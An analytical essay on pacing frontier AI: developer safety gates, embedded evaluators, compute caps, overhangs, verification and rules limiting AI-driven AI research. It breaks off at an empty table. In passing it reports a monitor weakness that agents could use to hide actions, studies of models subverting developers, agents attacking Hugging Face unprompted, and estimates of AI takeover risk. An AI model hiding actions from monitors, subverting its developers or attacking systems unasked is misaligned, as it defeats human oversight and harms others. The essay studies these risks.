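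Under OpenAI's proposed principles for training safety, several senior managers would review the safety case for each training run, and any one of them could veto the run, as the Chinese site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. Similarly, in UT Austin's design, a deployment doesn't go ahead if an engineer doesn't answer the request. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which would give them a reason to prepare it well, but perhaps also to play down problems.

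OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training. By November 18, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it went to outside customers. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. However, OpenAI writes the safety cases itself, and its own managers decide whether they are convincing.

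### How much the developers' own gates have proved

OpenAI stopped valuable work in 2026 without any regulator ordering it to, at what it called "great cost". This is good evidence that voluntary gates are not only for show. But only two of the six stops, the pause in Astra work on August 7 and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, appear to have followed from test results alone. The other four were at least partly responses to a model that had already overstepped.

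OpenAI reasonably concludes from this that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that limited, closely watched use has to supplement them. The long-horizon model supports this conclusion, since a rigid rule based on the existing tests would have allowed it. The approach works as long as the first failure is small. The first failure might be large for a model that can attack well-protected systems, which is why the Critical threshold calls for safeguards during development.

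Both companies have also judged their own compliance. Anthropic decided that its lapses posed minimal risk and then lengthened the interval it had failed to meet. OpenAI decided in August that its research systems were ready for the largest run. Both decisions may have been honest and reasonable, but a company that loses ground to competitors with every week of delay isn't a neutral judge. In California, by contrast, a driverless-car company can't lift its own suspension.

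### Outside checks

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study risks from AI systems, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when their findings came out on October 22, three weeks after training resumed.

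A longer arrangement began on November 16, when OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to some of its internal resources. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. Depending on the assessment, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo will have a team of six there for four months, examining whether:

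- training gave models any incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
- strong tests can provoke a model into doing so
- any model has attempted it during internal use
- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind such an attempt

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish evidence from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

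Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. The difference matters because an evaluator who gets only what a particular assessment requires may not know what else to ask for. The DMV was in that position when Cruise showed it a video. Even so, outsiders see much more under these terms than in a company's published report. The evaluators' main power is to publish, since the agreements as Mowshowitz describes them give them no veto over a training run.

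The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed in September, adds deadlines. After a meeting with the companies on December 3, the White House announced these milestones, according to CNA (2026):

| Date | What the companies have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
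| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models don't gain access to systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The public will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor's quality will be harder to judge because each company hires its own and the standards due in January are internal. A company could meet all four milestones without giving any outsider the power to hold back a model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could at least give auditors common requirements to check against.

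Common requirements would also address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge, because a careful company that stopped would fall less far behind if its competitors were bound by the same rule. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers agree on capability limits and show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI pointed to the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause. Anthropic has also set itself back by delaying the pretraining of new models by six weeks.

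Such a rule needs a measure that means the same thing at every company. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th piece of a text with N pieces, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/N)·Σᵢ ln pᵢ]

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity. The first limit would concern whether developers can still monitor a model reliably, because OpenAI has found that reliable monitoring gets harder as capability grows.

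Perplexity is easy to compute but hard to use as a gate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. A model could therefore become much better at finding security flaws while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. It hasn't said how the limits would be enforced or what part governments would play.

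## A yearly cap on the growth of training compute

Laboratories can compare compute more easily than perplexity, because compute is a count of basic arithmetic operations (FLOP). In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, Nardo (2023) proposed that humanity keep growth in the compute used for the largest training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so that compute would grow by a factor of less than about 1.58 (10^0.2) each year.

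The largest run allowed in year Y is

10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP

The formula starts from 2022, when the largest runs used about 10²⁴ FLOP. Nardo fixed this date in advance so that nobody could get a looser limit by dragging out negotiations. The limit for 2026 is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would not have been allowed until March 2029.

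One reader objected that every company without a GPT-4 would be agreeing to second-class status until then. Nardo replied that the limits on nuclear weapons had worked even though some countries kept theirs. The reader answered that those countries could threaten the rest with force, but OpenAI can't. A cap that started from today's largest training runs would be easier to accept, but it would reward the delay that Nardo wanted to discourage.

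Nardo offered the number as a shared goal, like the 2°C target for global warming, and deliberately left out enforcement and justification. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, had suggested the number, which matches the growth rate before the deep-learning boom began in 2012 and isn't derived from a measurement of danger.

### How fast a society can adapt

Five days later, Nardo did give a justification, based on how long economies take to absorb a new technology:

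1. An economy can adapt to new technology only up to some maximum rate.
2. Technology that arrives faster than this brings no extra benefit.
3. It does bring extra risks and costs.
4. AI is arriving faster than this.
5. AI should therefore slow down.

Economies adapt slowly. Prices and contracts take time to change, a degree takes three to six years, and by Nardo's rough estimate people change jobs every five to ten years. From these figures, Nardo guesses that an economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock the size of ChatGPT. Saying that there is a single maximum rate is a stronger claim, because the speed of adaptation varies. Countries that industrialised late could copy solutions from those that went first, and a programmer can change tools in an afternoon while a hospital takes years.

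The weakest claim is that faster progress brings no benefit. Nardo argues that GPT-4 could have come out between 2028 and 2033 with no loss, because firms reorganise slowly whichever chatbot they have. But a firm that starts late can skip the older models, as some developing countries skipped landlines, so it ends up with a better tool after the same number of years adapting.

This claim is also hard to reconcile with the one about costs. Nardo guessed that GPT-3.5 would move perhaps 10% of labour into other work and GPT-4 another 4%, and wanted to spread the change over years instead of three months. But if firms reorganise slowly, the job losses will be spread over years however quickly new models come out. A sudden shock would require firms to reorganise fast, and then they could also collect the benefits quickly.

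The argument is stronger for harms that don't depend on firms reorganising. A fraudster can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a bank may need years to change how it verifies customers. A slower pace would help institutions keep up with misuse, even if it postponed some benefits.

Nardo cites the three months between the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as evidence that AI is moving too fast. That gap doesn't measure growth in compute, but GPT-4 used about 28 times the compute of Nardo's 2022 starting point, an increase that takes 7.2 years under the cap and 2.1 years at fivefold growth a year. If society needs five to ten years for each increase of that size, the right cap is between 0.14 and 0.29 orders of magnitude a year, a range that includes Nardo's 0.2. This holds only if equal increases in compute cause equal disruption, which nobody has shown.

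### What better algorithms do to the cap

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that pace, a hundredfold rise takes about 2.9 years (2 ÷ log₁₀5). Under the cap, it takes 10 years (2 ÷ 0.2).

Developers also keep finding algorithms that get the same result from less compute. According to a common estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the compute needed falls about threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability. Their estimate, roughly sixfold a year, is higher but very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

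If the cap covers only raw compute, these gains come on top of it. In orders of magnitude, the two rates simply add up. With threefold algorithmic progress, effective compute grows by 0.20 + 0.48 = 0.68 a year under the cap and by 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 without it:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth of effective compute under the cap | Growth without it | Share of growth removed | Time for a hundredfold rise, with and without the cap |
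|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 (1.6-fold) | 0.70 (5-fold) | 71% | 10 and 2.9 years |
| Threefold | 0.68 (4.8-fold) | 1.18 (15-fold) | 42% | 3.0 and 1.7 years |
| Sixfold | 0.98 (9.5-fold) | 1.48 (30-fold) | 34% | 2.0 and 1.4 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.98 (95-fold) | 2.48 (300-fold) | 20% | 1.0 and 0.8 years |

The cap delays a hundredfold rise in effective compute by about seven years if algorithms do not improve, but by only 15 months if their efficiency grows threefold each year and eight months if it grows sixfold.

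Growth may also slow without a cap. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that the length of developers' training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile. On current trends, developers would reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, raw compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. With algorithmic progress of threefold a year, the cap would then remove 34% of effective growth instead of 42%.

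To account for better algorithms, Nardo's *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* suggests capping an "effective training footprint". If a new algorithm cuts the compute needed by a factor of r, the footprint of every model that uses it is multiplied by r. This makes the cap much stricter. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the raw compute in the largest run would have to shrink by 47% a year. If they became six times as efficient, it would have to shrink by 74%. Somebody would also have to set r, and published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress differ by a factor of twenty.

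A reader proposed tracking a basket of benchmarks, as economists track a basket of goods to measure inflation. Regulators could then tighten the limit on raw compute whenever scores rose too fast. The same reader warned that developers would have a reason to move into skills the basket doesn't cover.

The table assumes that algorithms improve at the same pace with or without a cap, which researchers dispute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that developers of the largest models have gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while developers of small models have gained far less. If so, a compute cap might also substantially slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely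 to slow progress dramatically. Both can be right, because researchers may use a small cluster to discover an idea that improves efficiency only in a large run.

The effect also depends on what the cap covers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E

Here A is the multiplier that algorithms add to compute, E is the compute spent on experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For A to grow at a steady rate, A^β has to grow as fast as E, so in the long run the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If a cap cut that growth from fivefold to 1.58-fold a year, algorithmic progress would eventually fall from threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, to 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. The cap would then remove 71% of effective growth.

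Nardo's cap applies to each training run, not to a developer's total compute. A developer that can't put all its chips into one enormous run can use them for thousands of small experiments, and its algorithms might improve faster than before.

### A fixed ceiling and a speed limit

Anthony Aguirre of the non-profit Future of Life Institute wants a ceiling that doesn't rise on a schedule. He made an early version of the case in *Close the Gates* (2023). In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes that no more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total may go into any model's output and that no AI system may run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He wants to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until people can show that it would be safe.

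Nardo's schedule doesn't reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2037. Aguirre wrote that no model had yet used that much compute, so his ceiling would not have constrained any developer at first. A developer using a tenth of that amount would reach the ceiling in 17 months if its training compute grew fivefold a year, and would then have to stop completely.

The speed limit exists because a model can often give better answers by computing for longer, and a cap on training doesn't prevent that. By Aguirre's rough conversion, 10²⁰ FLOP per second is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A system running at that speed would take about 116 days to use 10²⁷ FLOP.

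Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set out how to count training compute. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train the model it started from. If a small model learned from a larger model's outputs, the larger model's compute counts too. Discarded trials don't count. This exception is generous, because a developer that trains 100 versions with 10²⁶ FLOP each and keeps the best uses 10²⁸ FLOP but has to report only 10²⁶.

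To enforce the limits, Aguirre proposes that the United States first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the ceiling. Within about a year, companies would have to register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chipmakers would have to build controls into their chips. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would later oversee both. Chips in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working, so the governor could also switch off a model already in use, which few of the other gates allow.

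To stay equally strict, the ceiling would have to fall as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in five years, so the ceiling would have to be about 240 times lower. With a sixfold yearly improvement, it would have to be nearly 7,800 times lower. Aguirre accepts that compute might eventually become largely irrelevant as a measure of danger, and hopes the ceiling would allow time to build better rules.

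### Time for safety work at each stage

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wrote in 2026 that people need that time at each stage of development to make sure the next generation of AI won't cause a catastrophe. AI systems may come to do most or all of the research this requires, but they too will get further with more time.

Anthropic once planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, Nardo's cap on raw compute would lengthen the time between these increases from 6.1 months to 10.7. If AI systems did safety research ten times as fast as people, the extra 4.6 months would equal nearly four years of human work. But the same systems could speed up work on capabilities and shorten the interval again. A cap on training runs would also free chips that developers could use for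 automated safety research.

Delay also causes harm if it postpones a safe superintelligence that would cure diseases or prevent other disasters. Carlsmith notes that about 0.75% of people die each year and assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if superintelligence would end both the deaths and this risk, he argues, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for the first few years of delay but perhaps not for decades.

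That reasoning counts against a fixed schedule that lasts until 2050. Carlsmith prefers restraint that applies again at each new level, with a way to approve the next step once developers meet a safety standard. A yearly cap restricts developers even after they have met the standard, and it allows a small enough run by a developer that has made no progress on safety.

He also questions the belief that each country has to race whatever its rival does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. You have a reason to race if the rival is racing, but a strong reason to hold back if the rival is holding back, because racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Each country then mainly needs to know what the other is doing.

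### Unused compute and the sudden jump

The main objection in the discussion of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* is that a cap could create a compute overhang. If the cap rises more slowly than the supply of chips, unused capacity builds up until there is enough for a training run far above the limit. Someone who breaks the cap, or waits for it to end, can then make a sudden jump.

If the compute available for a single run kept growing fivefold a year while the cap rose 1.58-fold, the ratio of the largest possible run to the largest permitted one would grow about 3.2-fold each year. After two years someone could exceed the limit tenfold, and after five years about 300-fold. By Nardo's reasoning about adaptation, such a jump would be worse than the steady growth the cap replaced.

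Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger runs, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. With constant spending, available compute would grow by 30% a year while the cap grew by 58%, so a tenfold overhang would close in about 12 years. But developers also buy chips to serve customers, and they could switch those chips to training.

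*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how an overhang affects a pause agreed between two countries. In the model, compute doubles every six months and one country starts six months behind. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the other's frozen level. Two years later, with 16 times the compute, it would need only 5.7 months, which leaves its rival less time to notice and respond.

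In Gan's example, the agreement can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan assumed the inputs, so the results show how the problem works but don't predict how long a real agreement would last. Under Nardo's cap, the permitted level of training compute would keep rising, so a cheat would need more compute to exceed it than under a complete pause.

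One remedy is to relax the cap gradually instead of lifting it all at once. This prevents a sudden legal jump in training compute when the cap ends, as long as everyone keeps to the schedule. To close a tenfold gap in five years, the cap's yearly growth factor has to be 1.58 times that of available compute. If available compute grows by 30% a year, the cap has to roughly double each year. If available compute grows fivefold a year, the cap has to grow nearly eightfold, which is faster than the growth it was meant to restrain. Gradual relaxation works only if growth in the supply of chips has also slowed, and it doesn't stop a cheat from using the whole overhang at once.

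Governments could limit the supply of chips, which would prevent both legal and illegal jumps. They would have to act before the overhang built up and control nearly all of the supply. Aguirre thinks they could, because one company makes the machines that etch advanced chips and another makes the vast majority of the chips. However, this would also take chips away from harmless uses, such as running existing models for customers.

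Aguirre's less drastic option is to build chips that connect only to others on an approved list. Owners could keep them for everyday work but couldn't join them into a cluster large enough for a forbidden run. This would work as long as large runs needed very fast connections between chips and owners couldn't disable the control.

### What inspectors can see and what they can't

A very large training run is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a building to hold them. Inspectors can count the chips and compare the amount of computation those chips could have done with the amount the owner reports. They can also check a chip's location by timing its replies to signed messages. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres from the sender. Aguirre also proposes that chips produce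 cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute used in a run.

Running a smaller cluster for longer is a poor way to get around the cap, because a developer computing at a tenth of Aguirre's speed limit would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to track. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, written when OpenAI's o3 was new, reported that developers were increasing it about tenfold every few months. At that pace, it could match the total compute of the largest training runs within about a year. A cap that counted only a model's initial training would not cover any of the compute used for reinforcement learning.

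Nardo and Aguirre both count later training towards a model's total, but inspectors would still have to find it. A developer could start from one base model and train twenty specialist models in separate runs, each under the limit. Nardo's rule adds up their compute if the developer combines them into one system, so an inspector would need to know how each part was trained. In reinforcement learning, a model also spends much of its time attempting tasks, which may look like serving customers to an inspector who sees only how busy the chips are.

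Limiting the computation used to run a model raises the same difficulty. Aguirre's speed limit covers networks that work together as one system, but a developer could run a thousand copies that pass work to one another through shared files. Each copy would appear to be under the limit, and an inspector would have to discover that they were connected.

Better algorithms and cheaper chips also make dangerous runs easier to hide. If the compute needed for the same result falls threefold a year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, matching a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.1 million in five years, provided the gains apply at that scale. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

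Carlsmith estimates how long algorithmic progress would take to undermine a pause. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, an outlaw project with 10% of the leader's compute catches up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% catches up in about four and a half. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, these times drop to about 15 months and two and a half years. A pause might slow algorithmic research, but AI systems that do the research could speed it up.

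Research on algorithms is harder for inspectors to monitor than chips. Carlsmith thinks that the surveillance needed to rule out secret work on algorithms would be much more frightening than monitoring chips, and that this could defeat a pause lasting decades. He still expects that a large coalition of countries could prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, which he thinks would be the most valuable ones for safety research.

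## Proposed speed limits on AI that does AI research

A cap on training compute restricts the largest runs, but it doesn't directly restrict the search for better algorithms, and AI systems now do a growing share of that work. If each model speeds up research on the next, progress could become self-reinforcing, which is called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, a model would design and build its successor without human involvement. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that this hadn't happened and wasn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

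A month later, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that this would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

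### How much AI already speeds up its own development

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on November 5. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but considers that share very uncertain. The measured acceleration may also be exaggerated, because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop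 further progress in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion.

If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.72 ÷ 1.9, or about 38%, of current progress, not counting whatever it was already contributing before October 2025. So people probably still account for most of the progress, which fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR, that they use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

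Outsiders would have struggled to see the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump and otherwise steady progress. The faster trend is clear only when the unreleased models are included. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That worry is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's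 judgement.

Based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed its threshold for automated research. The policy doesn't require a pause at that threshold, so any slowdown would have to come from a new rule.

### Four rules the US government could impose

The week after the letter came out, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposed four such rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. Its main aim with these rules is to reduce the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control. It calls the proposals tentative, and its numbers are examples or best guesses.

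| Rule | What a company must do | What auditors have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all its compute to serve outside customers | That it uses none for anything else |
| Minimum shares of compute | Use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Where the compute goes and what the company publishes |
| Older models for research | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to do AI research | Which of a model's tasks count as AI research |
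| Risk ceiling | Keep the assessed risk of existential catastrophe below about 1% a month | Everything that affects the risk |

A pause is the simplest rule to enforce, and companies could keep earning money from their existing models. The AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap. Companies might generate training data in advance, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. They could use both as soon as the pause ended.

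The second rule allows some research to continue. The 70% minimum protects revenue, and the 25% minimum supports safety work that companies might otherwise neglect. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

The safety share is hard to enforce because much research improves both safety and capability. A better way to understand a model's errors, for example, can make the model safer and more useful to customers. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish research done with the compute reserved for safety, instead of having a regulator classify it. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

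But researchers who must publish everything may avoid using the company's real code, and may then learn little about its real models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a 5% share, small enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capability research. Companies could withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's architecture, and ask auditors to approve further omissions. Regulators would raise the share towards 25% once the arrangement was producing safety research without much capability research.

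The AI Futures Project modeled the effect by assuming that companies adopt these shares once AI can fully automate software engineering. It also assumed that devoting a quarter to safety speeds up capabilities as much as devoting another 5% to them directly. The slowdown comes mostly while AI is still relatively weak. The group considers this a serious drawback, because extra time is more useful later, when the dangers are greater and stronger AI systems can help with safety research.

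A fixed share also restricts a growing company less and less in absolute terms. Suppose a company spends half its compute on capabilities and its total compute doubles each year. The rule would cut that share to an effective tenth of the total, counting the spillover from safety work. After about 2.3 years, the company would have as much effective compute for capabilities as it had before the rule. Regulators would have to keep raising the minimums to hold it below that amount. The AI Futures Project wants them to adjust the minimums as they measure new models.

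Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, would limit the amount of compute companies use for internal research and development, instead of the share. They would face a hard cap on the total and a progressive tax on what they used below it. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model escaping control, while the tax is for harms that grow gradually and that society needs time to absorb. A separate cap on individual training runs would make evasion harder.

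The cap covers small experiments as well as large runs, which closes a gap in Nardo's proposal. The tax also lets companies decide which experiments are worth paying for, whereas a fixed share limits promising and wasteful experiments alike. Still, someone has to set the cap and the tax rates, and better algorithms would let companies do more research with the same compute. Calero wants regulators to be able to change the cap and the rates as evidence comes in, and is unsure whether slowing down will ever be desirable.

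### Why a nine-month lag matters most when progress is fast

Under the third rule, a company could train a new model and sell it immediately but would have to wait nine months before using it for AI research. The public would therefore get each model before it helped build its successors. The wait would also delay any chance for a model with hidden aims to sabotage research or pass those aims on to the next model.

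A simple calculation shows how the effect depends on the speed of progress. Let A measure how much AI research the newest model can do, and suppose that AI does all the research. Without a lag, progress at time t depends on the newest model:

dA/dt = k·A(t)

A then grows exponentially at rate k. With a lag of τ months, progress depends on the model from τ months earlier:

dA/dt = k·A(t − τ)

If growth settles at a new steady rate r, then A is proportional to e^(rt), and substituting this gives

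r = k·e^(−rτ)

With a nine-month lag, a doubling time of 12 months becomes about 17 months, one of 4 months becomes about 8.4, and one of 1 month becomes about 4.3. The rule slows the slowest case by a factor of 1.4 and the fastest by a factor of 4.3. Researchers lose little by using a nine-month-old model when progress is slow, because it is nearly as good as the newest one, but it is far behind when progress is fast.

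This calculation is only illustrative. It assumes that human researchers and additional compute contribute nothing, k stays constant, new models arrive continuously and nobody breaks the rule. METR's figures suggest that the first assumption is still false. If AI drives 38% of growth and people drive the rest without lag, the same nine months would lengthen a four-month doubling time to only about 5.4 months. The rule would slow growth more as AI took over more of the work.

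The AI Futures Project's more detailed model gives a similar result. The lag allows faster progress than minimum shares of compute do at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high levels. The group also hopes that people who doubt AI will improve itself rapidly could accept the rule, since it should have little effect if they are right.

To enforce a speed limit, auditors would have to distinguish AI research from other work. A model that proposes a new training algorithm is clearly doing research, but one that repairs a general-purpose data tool may also speed up the next training run. Ideally the rule would exempt safety research, testing and monitoring. Companies could dispute what each exemption covers, though, and the AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to evade.

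### A monthly allowance of risk

The fourth rule would directly cap the estimated risk of catastrophe. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company above the cap could slow down or make its work safer by running more monitors or choosing a less efficient design that people can inspect. A company with a convincing safety case could move faster.

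The figure of about 1% a month comes from an example. The AI Futures Project supposes that it would take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during this period at 75%, and thinks the rule might lower the chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total would be

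1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

But the rule is supposed to make this period longer. If it lasted 30 months and all three companies used their full allowance, the total risk would reach about 60%. Keeping it at 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.57% a month. A monthly ceiling therefore also needs a limit on total risk, or a company could slow down and still create more risk overall.

The AI Futures Project concedes that a 1% monthly risk is enormously high. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft to one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and an AI accident of this kind could permanently disempower humanity. But the group expects that keeping the risk even that low will be very hard when AI is changing rapidly.

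Nobody could check the estimates against a track record, either. Ruling out a monthly risk of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 company-months without a catastrophe, by the same calculation as for an agent's clean deployments. Three companies would need more than eight years to accumulate that record, and a single catastrophe could make it impossible to revise the estimate afterward.

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be the best of its four rules. The lag and the compute shares restrict a company even when its work is safe, and neither rule covers what it should do when it catches a model misbehaving. The company should then withdraw the model and fix the cause, and a risk ceiling gives it an incentive to do so. But the ceiling needs skilled assessors and much more preparation, so the group recommends starting with a pause if the danger is close, then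 adopting either the compute shares or the lag, and moving to the ceiling later.

The group is confident that aggressive slowing should begin once companies would rather fire all their software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting now would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. All of them want the government to try moderate versions immediately.

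### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei argued in two essays for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

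He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. Current models do show it, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, that democratic countries and their companies then agree on limits, and that those countries finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wanted government support for the second step because some kinds of cooperation between competing companies would be legally difficult.

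*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the field as a whole. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and he believes companies can build it safely.

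The speed limit is a waiting period. For the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is the AI Futures Project's third rule with a shorter lag, so the same calculation applies. Under its assumptions, the doubling times in months would be:

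| Doubling time with no wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
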